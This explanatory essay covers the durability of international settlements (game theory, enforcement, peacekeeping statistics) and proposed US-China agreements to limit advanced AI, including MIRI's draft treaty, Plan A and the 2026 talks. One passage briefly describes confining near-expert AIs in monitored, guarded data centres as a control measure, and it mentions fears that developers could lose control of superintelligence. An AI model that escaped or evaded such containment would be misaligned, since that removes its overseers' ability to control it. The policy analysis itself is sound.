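# Self-enforcing and externally enforced settlements: why international agreements last, and what could hold an agreement on advanced AI

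## What a settlement between states is, and what can make it last

A settlement is an agreement, written or tacit, that fixes what rival parties may do and what each of them gets. Examples include peace treaties, arms limits, and the bargains that the winners of a great war make about the world after it. A court can make two companies keep a contract, but states have no such court above them. Some of their settlements still hold for generations, while others collapse within weeks, and political scientists have spent decades trying to explain the difference. The question now also matters for advanced AI, because researchers and campaigners have proposed agreements to limit it, above all between the United States and China.

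A regime is wider than a treaty. In the usual definition, from *Structural causes and regime consequences*, it consists of the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in one area, such as whaling or trade. Raustiala (2000) notes in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that a regime may contain several treaties or none. An alliance is a promise between states to help one another in war, usually against a third state. An international order is the whole set of settlements, institutions and accepted rules that governs relations among the main powers in a period.

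### Anarchy

In the study of international relations, anarchy means only that no authority above states can enforce contracts between them, not that there is disorder. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) describes the same condition in civil wars, where a country has split into armed camps and has no central government to keep order and no police or courts to enforce an agreement. Research on civil wars can therefore teach something about treaties between states, although the two cases differ in important ways.

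States can cooperate under anarchy, meaning without a government above them. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observes that relations between states sometimes resemble Hobbes's state of nature and sometimes a civil society, and asks why. Anarchy is present in both cases, so it cannot fully explain either.

States find it hard to believe each other's promises because no world government enforces them. War harms both sides, so there is nearly always some bargain that both would prefer to fighting, as Fearon showed under very broad conditions in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still miss that bargain. First, each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent them. Second, a state may be unable to commit credibly to the bargain.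 A promise is credible if its maker would still want to keep it when the time came. If a world government enforced contracts, states could bind themselves to use their weapons only in defence. Without one, a rival has to guess from the weapons whether they are meant for defence or attack.

Some scholars object to the word "anarchy". Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), argues that anarchy traditionally means the absence of legitimate authority, and that once states believe a rule ought to be obeyed, the rule is an authority over them. Daase, Deitelhoff and Witt (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room of International Relations*, go further and treat rule, meaning relations of command and subordination, as the defining feature of international order. Both criticisms have force, particularly for weak states, which other states regularly order about. But neither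 refutes the narrower point that nobody can reliably compel a great power to honour a contract.

### Why both sides cheat when they meet only once

The standard model of this predicament is the prisoner's dilemma. *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* (Axelrod, 1981) used a repeated version to study cooperation without central authority, in international politics among other fields. In the single-round version, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so self-interested players both defect.

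Suppose two states, A and B, have signed an arms limit. Each must now decide whether to comply or cheat, without seeing what the other decides. Four payoffs are possible, and the numbers stand for how much a state values each result:

- T, the temptation, is what a state gets by cheating while the other complies: 5.
- C is what each gets if both comply: 3.
- N is what each gets if there is in effect no agreement, because both cheat: 1.
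- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a state gets by complying while the other cheats: 0.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. Signing an agreement beforehand changes nothing, because the signature does not alter any of the four payoffs.

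Each state has two motives to cheat. The first is greed, because T is greater than C and a state gains by exploiting the other. The second is fear, because N is greater than S and a state that expects to be cheated protects itself by cheating. If T were 2 instead of 5, the greed would disappear. A state confident that the other would comply would then comply too, and the two would only need to reassure each other. Much of the disagreement about real rivalries is about whether T is in fact greater than C, which is an assumption of the game.

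Fear also varies with circumstances. Walter notes that states with strong defences and active forces may be no worse off after a betrayal than they were before the settlement, in which case S is close to N. In a civil war, where a settlement requires the rebels to disarm, S can mean annihilation.

### Three supports

A settlement can last despite these incentives only if something changes the parties' payoffs or what they want. Hurd distinguishes three reasons why an actor might obey a rule: fear of punishment by an enforcer, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate. These correspond fairly closely to the three things that can make a settlement last.

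One thing that can make a settlement last is the parties' own interest in keeping it. Two countries may keep their tariffs low, for example, because each expects the other to raise its tariffs in response to a breach. That threat works only if they expect to keep dealing with each other.

An outside guarantor can also help a settlement last. According to Walter, Sudan's Anya Nya rebels delayed signing the Addis Ababa peace agreement until the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, personally guaranteed their safety. In the arms-limit game, suppose a guarantor imposes a penalty worth 3 on any state that cheats. Cheating on a complier then yields 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from complying. Cheating on a cheater yields −2 instead of 1, which is less than the 0 from complying. In general, the penalty has to be larger than both the gain from cheating on a complier (T − C) and the gain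 from cheating on a cheater (N − S), and certain enough that the parties count on it. A further problem is whether anyone can make the guarantor keep its own promise.

The last is an internalised norm, a rule that a party has come to follow as a matter of course. Hurd's example is sovereignty. States largely take for granted that they should not intervene in one another's territory, which fits poorly with the idea that they refrain only from fear or calculation. On Hurd's account, a state that has internalised a rule has redefined its interests to match it, and so sees no conflict between interest and obligation. Hurd therefore rejects treating the norm as one more penalty in the state's payoffs, such as a guilty conscience.

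Coercion, self-interest and legitimacy hold up differently under strain. Where a rule rests on coercion, Hurd expects heavy spending on surveillance and poor compliance whenever the enforcer isn't watching. Where it rests on self-interest, the parties keep recalculating and will leave as soon as they find something better, so an arrangement that looks solid can change drastically when the payoffs shift. Legitimate rules take fewer resources to maintain, because parties comply out of habit and deliberate only when they consider breaking a rule, though Hurd adds that legitimacy takes more resources to build in the short run.

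Settlements usually rest on more than one kind of support. According to Hurd, most social structures begin in coercion or self-interest and may later gain legitimacy, so an old settlement tends to combine supports from different periods of its history. Combining them also helps because one support can make up for another that is weak at the time. For example, a guarantor can keep two enemies apart long enough for trade between them to become worth protecting.

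This mixture of motives makes it hard to tell why a state complies. A state that leaves its neighbour's border alone might fear the neighbour's allies, value the trade, or never have considered moving the border, and its behaviour would look the same in each case. Hurd argues that this difficulty does not justify assuming self-interest or coercion by default, since those explanations need evidence about motives just as much as legitimacy does. That seems right, and it means that a long record of calm is, by itself, little evidence of how a settlement would fare if one of its supports were removed.

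### Lasting, obeying and making a difference

People often call an agreement successful without saying which of three things they mean. Durability is how long the agreement, or the peace it established, lasts. Compliance is whether the parties' behaviour matches the rules. Effectiveness, in Raustiala's definition, is how much a rule changes behaviour in the desired way, compared with what the parties would otherwise have done.

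An agreement can last and be complied with yet change almost nothing. Raustiala reports that for most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly the catch the whaling industry wanted anyway. Recorded compliance was almost perfect, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures, and the treaties had almost no effect on whaling. After the Soviet collapse, several successor states complied perfectly with environmental treaties because their factories had stopped running. A cap on AI training set above anything either side planned to build would likewise last and be complied with, but it would not change what either side built.

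Speed limits show the reverse. Most drivers exceed them, but they drive more slowly than they would with no limit. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a standard of "reasonable" speed, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the opening months. Part of that rise may have come from drivers attracted by the absence of a limit, since most of the very fast drivers were from out of state.

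States rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to violate, so the treaties that exist are disproportionately ones that states find easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, answering an optimistic school of researchers who had concluded from the good record of treaty compliance that enforcement hardly mattered. They illustrated it with a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent, finds no more mistakes at concerts than in a rival district and declares rehearsals useless, when the orchestras may simply have switched to easier music.

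Downs and colleagues call the missing variable "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a tariff treaty, where each side would otherwise charge 100 per cent, a threat to suspend the treaty for two periods can protect a 5 per cent cut. No threat, even one to abandon the treaty for ever, can protect a cut deeper than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the general result is more robust. The more an agreement changes behaviour, the more states can gain by breaking it, and the stronger its supports have to be. So the long life of a shallow agreement is poor evidence that a deep one would survive.

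### Measuring how long peace lasts

Counting how many settlements failed is an inadequate way to study durability, because it ignores how long each peace lasted. Fortna shows this in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), using 115 spells of peace in or after civil wars, of which 47 had ended in renewed war by the end of 1999. A simple count treats Rwanda's return to war in 1990, after 26 years of peace, the same as its return in 1994, after less than one. It also treats every peace that is still holding as a success, though some will fail later.

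Survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, deals with both problems. It records how long each peace lasted, and it enters a peace that still holds as having lasted *at least* so many years. Its central quantity is the hazard: the risk that a peace fails in a given period, given that it has survived until then. A hazard ratio compares the hazards of two groups. Suppose peace without peacekeepers has a 10 per cent chance of failing each year, and peace with them a 5 per cent chance. The hazard ratio is 0.5. After ten years about 35 of every 100 settlements in the first group would survive, against about 60 in the second. (Halving the hazard does not halve the number of failures, which here falls from 65 to 40.)

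No choice of method removes the deeper problem, which is selection. Wars do not get treaties or peacekeepers at random. Suppose there are 200 ceasefires, half easy to keep and half hard. Without peacekeepers, 20 per cent of the easy ones fail and 60 per cent of the hard ones. Peacekeepers halve the risk in both kinds, but the United Nations sends them mostly to hard cases, so a simple comparison of ceasefires with and without peacekeepers understates their effect. Now suppose there are another 200 ceasefires with the same mix but without peacekeepers. Treaties have no effect on these, but mostly the parties to easy cases sign them, so the ceasefires with treaties fail less often.

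| | Easy cases that fail | Hard cases that fail | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200: peacekeepers | 2 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 26 of 100 |
| First 200: no peacekeepers | 16 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 28 of 100 |
| Second 200: treaty | 16 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 28 of 100 |
| Second 200: no treaty | 4 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 52 of 100 |

Reading only the last column would lead to two false conclusions: that peacekeepers are nearly useless and that treaties cut failure almost in half.

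Fortna's real figures closely resemble the first two rows. War resumed in about 42 per cent of cases without peacekeepers and 39 per cent of those with them, a difference that could easily be chance. But peacekeepers who deploy with the parties' consent tend to go where the war ended without a winner, and peace after a stalemate is more fragile than peace after a victory. Among post-Cold War conflicts with no clear winner, peace failed in 8 of 16 cases without UN peacekeepers and in 8 of 23 with them, though these numbers are small. Fortna's fuller analysis, which also allows for other differences between the cases, finds that peacekeeping makes an important contribution to stable peace.

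For treaties the bias can run the other way. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) used Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which members give up restrictions on payments for current trade, to ask whether states comply because a treaty binds them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, so evidence of screening does not refute an effect on behaviour. This is logically correct, but it leaves open how large the effect is, and the two sides also disagreed about the statistics. Simmons, reviewing the wider field, describes the available corrections for selection as highly imperfect.

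Such corrections can adjust only for measured differences, and the will to keep a peace is hard to measure. Caplan and Hoeffler (2017), in *Why peace endures*, examined 205 episodes of peace since 1990 and found it difficult to explain statistically why peace endures. They also studied six countries in detail, including Burundi and Nepal.

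## What an agreement to limit advanced AI would contain

An agreement to limit advanced AI would restrict how companies and governments build the most capable AI models, much as arms treaties restrict missiles or warships. No such agreement exists, but since late 2025 researchers have written proposals detailed enough to examine term by term. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out what the group calls Plan A.

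Both groups fear that developers would lose control of a superintelligence and that human extinction could follow. Both also think that neither the United States nor China can usefully stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

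### Why the usual limit is on compute

AI companies train a model by having computers adjust its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its answers improve. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Better algorithms also improve models, but an algorithm may be known to only one researcher. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which outsiders can see and count much more easily.

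Few firms can make the chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, the American company NVIDIA designs most of them and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, adds Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on the Chinese side. Auditors at a handful of factories could therefore track new chips from the start. Most chips then go into data centres that are hard to hide, some as large as small cities. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026).

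A fixed limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall about threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, slow down research, or accept that the limit will stop working.

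The narrow supply chain also lets one country withhold chips from another, as the United States now does. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that export controls have been very successful. It says that Chinese developers have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and illicitly copying American models' abilities. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Withholding chips complicates a joint limit, because a country cut off from foreign chips has reason to make its own. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that China has ordered few of the NVIDIA chips it may still buy, because it is building its own supply. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. As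 China catches up, a limit will depend less on pressure on NVIDIA and TSMC and more on access to Chinese factories.

### The MIRI draft

Under the draft, what a developer may do depends mainly on how many operations a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and expected FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, and monitors can pause it |
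| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

Post-training is further training of an existing model, for example to make it reason better. A lower ceiling makes sense for post-training because the developer starts from a model that is already strong.

These ceilings are low enough to prohibit repeating the training runs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, this is a very deep agreement, since without it both countries would train far larger models.

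Signatories would also have to find their existing AI chips and move them into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep a cluster stronger than 16 H100s anywhere else. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The size of this exemption fits the FLOP limits fairly well. An H100 does roughly 10^15 useful operations a second during training, so a cheat with 16 of them could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. Joining many small clusters over a network would shorten that time, which is presumably why the draft restricts research on distributed training.

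The agreement would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and training methods that would sharply raise general ability or cut the compute required. Medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow uses would stay unrestricted. Scher and colleagues say banning research is normally a bad idea, but that a limit on compute alone would let abilities keep rising through better algorithms. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so interviews and whistleblowers could help show whether it has stopped. This evidence would be much less certain than a count of chips.

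An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous consent. Beneath it, a technical body would track chips, monitor training and update the definitions. Its director-general could change a threshold in an emergency for up to thirty days without the Council's approval.

If one party suspected another of cheating, the suspected party would have five days to respond to an inquiry. The Council could then order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Signatories could also restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities concerned. They would have to explain their reasons publicly and stop when the forbidden work stopped.

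The agreement would be externally enforced against small states, because the United States and China could jointly punish one that began a forbidden project. Between those two, it would have to be self-enforcing. The Council approves surprise inspections and confirms violations, but it acts by consensus, so on MIRI's account either country could apparently block a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and its power to retaliate.

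The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades, but a state could leave after giving a year's notice. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and hurt the companies involved. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

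### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a year-by-year story and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but an American president offers China a deal and the two governments delay it until 2040.

Under Plan A, both governments would first order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from each country would check the deliveries. The governments would then trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large sites, which Plan A estimates would locate 98.5 per cent of them. The chips would go to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side could see what the other's chips were doing. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet. Astral Codex Ten says it would take one or two years to develop, and 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost in the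 single-digit billions of dollars. Each government would go on regulating its own companies, so Plan A has no counterpart to the Council whose inspectors approve individual training runs.

The team assumes that each side will hide the remaining 1.5 per cent and use it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The team considers its modelling of covert projects quite uncertain, and a good deal depends on that estimate.

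Once the audits work, training speeds up again in the early 2030s. The same companies train the models in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on model capability that both countries raise by the same amount at the same time. People worldwide can use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at AI about as able as the best human experts. Guards and monitoring systems confine these AIs to secure data centres, where they work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Superintelligence follows in 2040, though the pause could last longer if alignment is still unsolved. Data centres built after the deal are designed to be easy for the other side to destroy, to discourage either country from leaving the deal.

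Even with the slowdown, only 8 per cent of Americans in the story still have jobs by 2036–37, and the economy grows so fast that governments cap its growth at one doubling a year.

MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree partly about how long an agreement between rivals can last. Scher and colleagues want to be ready for a pause of decades, because alignment may prove very hard. The AI Futures Project expects a treaty to break down eventually, so it wants to finish the work before then. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which "barely made it two years". According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that Plan A's agreement would collapse or become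 seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. That is a risk of roughly 6 per cent a year. If it stayed constant, only about one such agreement in seven would survive thirty years intact. The risk might well fall as the parties got used to the arrangement, but the estimate is a problem for anyone who wants a long pause.

The two plans also treat research in nearly opposite ways. The MIRI draft has states prohibit some of it, while Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their models so that outsiders can spot unsafe practices and hidden biases. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that openness could spread an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, making limits on data centres useless. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting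 what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy has its own problem, because if only the two governments knew such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. The AI Futures Project also said that a stricter shutdown, which it calls Plan S, might be better than Plan A.

An agreement could limit either the computation used to train a model or the model's capability. A developer can calculate how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts, but nobody can yet reliably predict how capable the model will be. A capability limit therefore needs tests that both countries accept, and it leaves more room for dispute about whether a model has exceeded it. However, it doesn't become outdated when algorithms improve.

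Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours; Friedman reports individual estimates of 3 to 15 per cent. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. That is a good reason not to treat Plan A as a forecast, but a weaker reason to ignore its terms, since one can still ask whether two governments that had accepted them would keep them.

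### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments have so far agreed to much less. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They did agree to start talks, which *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) described as the first on AI under the Trump administration. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) confirmed on 24 September that officials had just held them.

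At a summit in Washington that week, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They published separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the American title does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough at the summit, though analysts thought the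 new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. The next day, Bessent described one guardrail, under which humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not launch major military operations on its own. Such a promise limits how armies use AI but not how capable the AI becomes.

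Trump rejected wider rules on the same day. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on press pool reports, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". The difference matters a little, because a president who objects only to "globalist" rules could still accept a deal with China alone. In both reports, Trump also refused to accept anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His words are weak evidence of what China would sign, because a state that trails in a race gives up less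 by calling for restraint.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What people in the AI companies have asked for

Some of the pressure for limits comes from inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Building these tools would come well before any treaty that uses them.

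In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a law for the leading American companies. The law would require them to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their labs, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that the regulated companies shape to suit themselves.

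A wait of 60 to 90 days is far shorter than a halt of decades, or even Plan A's ten-year delay, and it would bind only one country. It might still help an international agreement, because an American government with evaluators in its own labs could more easily show China what those labs were doing.

### The distance still to cover

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their treaty immediately, and MIRI describes steps towards it. The two countries first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts to track its own chips. Next they open secure channels between senior officials, disclose what their most powerful systems can do and warn each other of major training runs. They then negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them.

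The incident channel of September 2026 is part of the middle stage. The published wording does not provide for warnings of training runs or tracking of chips, and neither government has accepted any ceiling on training. Bessent told CNBC that the promise about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". That makes it easier to keep than a limit on training, which would directly affect competition.

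## Agreements that hold because keeping them pays

Some agreements last although no outsider decides whether a breach has occurred, assesses the damage or imposes a penalty. In Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), each party decides for itself whether to continue, and it stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected value today of its future gains from continuing. Telser applied this rule to buyers and sellers who trade repeatedly, but it also explains how two states can keep an arms limit that both would break if they dealt with each other only once.

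### What the future is worth

Suppose the two states in the arms-limit game face the same choice every year, with the same payoffs: 5 for cheating on a complier (T), 3 for mutual compliance (C) and 1 for no agreement (N). Each complies until the other cheats, and then never complies again. Game theorists call this policy a grim trigger.

How well the threat deters a state depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the state values next year's payoffs compared with this year's. At δ = 0.8, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.8 today if it comes next year and 0.64 if it comes the year after.

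A state that cheats gains T − C, which is 2, in the first year. In every later year it gets N instead of C, and so loses 2. The loss starts next year and never ends, which gives it a present value of δ(C − N)/(1 − δ). By Telser's rule, the state keeps the agreement if

T − C ≤ δ(C − N)/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − N).

Here the right-hand side is 2/4, so the agreement holds if each state values next year at least half as much as this year.

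The discount factor δ reflects more than patience. It also depends on how likely a state thinks the agreement is to still matter next year. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) includes unstable governments, elections and chance changes in an agreement's value among the reasons to discount the future. Suppose a government values a guaranteed payoff next year at 0.95 of the same payoff today, and sees a 10 per cent chance that something other than cheating will end the agreement first. Its discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Pessimism about an agreement's survival therefore weakens the agreement. If Washington and Beijing were as doubtful about Plan A's survival as the AI Futures Project is, each would have less reason to keep it.

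### When nobody sees the cheating

The calculation so far assumes that the other state finds out within a year. If cheating goes unseen for L years, the cheater collects T in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − N).

| Years before the other side responds (L) | Lowest δ at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

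For a state with a discount factor of δ = 0.8, complying forever is worth 15. Cheating is worth 9 if the other side responds after one year and about 16.8 if it responds after four, so the state would keep a well-monitored agreement but break a badly monitored one.

Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time, and defines the lag as the time before the other state can detect the breach or respond to it. A year that a government spends arguing about the evidence helps the cheater as much as a year of successful concealment. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, had a short lag because each side could easily tell if the other had resumed testing and could reply in kind. The two had spent the previous six years negotiating a ban on all tests, but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its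 soil.

How the gains are divided also matters. Suppose the two states would do equally well without an agreement, and they split the same total of 6 into 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 3. The state that gets 2 now needs a discount factor of at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75, for compliance to be worthwhile. Fearon's general result is that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, because the party with the smaller share is more tempted to leave. A weaker state will accept a worse share because it suffers more without an agreement.

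### Punishments that somebody would carry out

The grim trigger's weakness is that after a breach it gives both states 1 a year forever, when both could get 3 by cooperating again. The injured state has as much reason as the cheater to abandon the punishment, and a state that foresees this won't be deterred from cheating. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would never both prefer to cancel the punishment.

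One way to build such an agreement is to make the punishment benefit the injured state. Suppose that in the year after a breach, the cheater complies and the injured state does not, and that both then return to complying. The injured state will insist on this penalty because it gets 5 that year, more than the 3 it would get by forgiving. The cheater gets 0 that year but 3 the next, which is at least as good as refusing and owing the same penalty later if δ ≥ 1/3. Cheating brings 5 and then 0, while complying brings 3 in both years, so the penalty deters a breach only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. This believable punishment is milder than the grim trigger, so it needs more patient states.

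In an AI agreement, the penance could be for the offender to leave its data centres idle while the injured state trains a model as large as the one the offender built in secret. The MIRI draft comes close to this with a provision that would make an offender give up hardware. Such a penance could work only if the breach left the injured state strong enough to insist on it.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, contrasts a threat that worked with one that could not. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. WTO rules then allowed the European Union to retaliate, and the EU drew up a list of American goods to put tariffs on, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the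 EU's tariffs were due to begin in December 2003. The EU had good reason to carry out its threat, and according to Barrett, the harm would have fallen on the United States alone.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in one period had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. The country had to carry out this penalty itself, so it could fail to comply again. It also had to agree to its own limit for the next period, so it could hold out for a generous one. The other members could suspend its right to trade emission permits, but that would have changed the price of permits and hurt some of the countries that had complied.

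Barrett adds that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. The MIRI draft's last resort, an attack on the forbidden facility, would be a credible threat against a small state but much less credible between two nuclear powers, where deterrence would depend mostly on milder and quicker measures.

### Why a long future also delays agreement

Before states can enforce an agreement they have to settle on one, and there are nearly always several that both would prefer to none. Fearon's 1998 article models both problems together. Two states first bargain over two deals, each preferring a different one. Each holds out, losing out from having no agreement, until one gives way. They then play the repeated game under the chosen deal.

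A higher δ makes either deal easier to enforce. It also makes holding out more attractive, because the future benefits of the better deal count for more and another year of waiting matters relatively little. In one of Fearon's examples, each year without a deal loses each side five times the yearly difference between the better deal and the worse one. If the two sides discount the future by 10 per cent a year, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time, even when they bargain as wastefully as the model allows. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, the same formula gives only about an 18 per cent chance of agreement within a year, and the average wait rises from one year to five.

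The result depends on only two deals being possible. Fearon concedes that when states can offer compromises, bargaining theory gives no clear answer, though long stand-offs remain possible if neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal. His historical evidence is suggestive. In a June 1955 memo, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles knew that the arms race was costly and expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first.

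The model also suggests two readings of the AI talks of 2026. When states think that nobody could monitor an agreement, Fearon expects them to discuss monitoring, sign something vague, or not bargain at all. The "minimum guardrails" of November fit that description. They also fit Dulles's reasoning, since an American government that believes it is ahead, and that China is many years behind in making chips, has a reason to wait for better terms. Better monitoring would help if doubts about monitoring are the obstacle, but would do little if the United States is waiting for better terms. Trump's public resistance to rules on AI points to the second reading.

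### Treaties with many members

When many states share a problem, each can hope that the others will solve it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models, one of them renegotiation-proof, to study treaties that no third party can enforce. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a treaty can improve little on what they would do without it.

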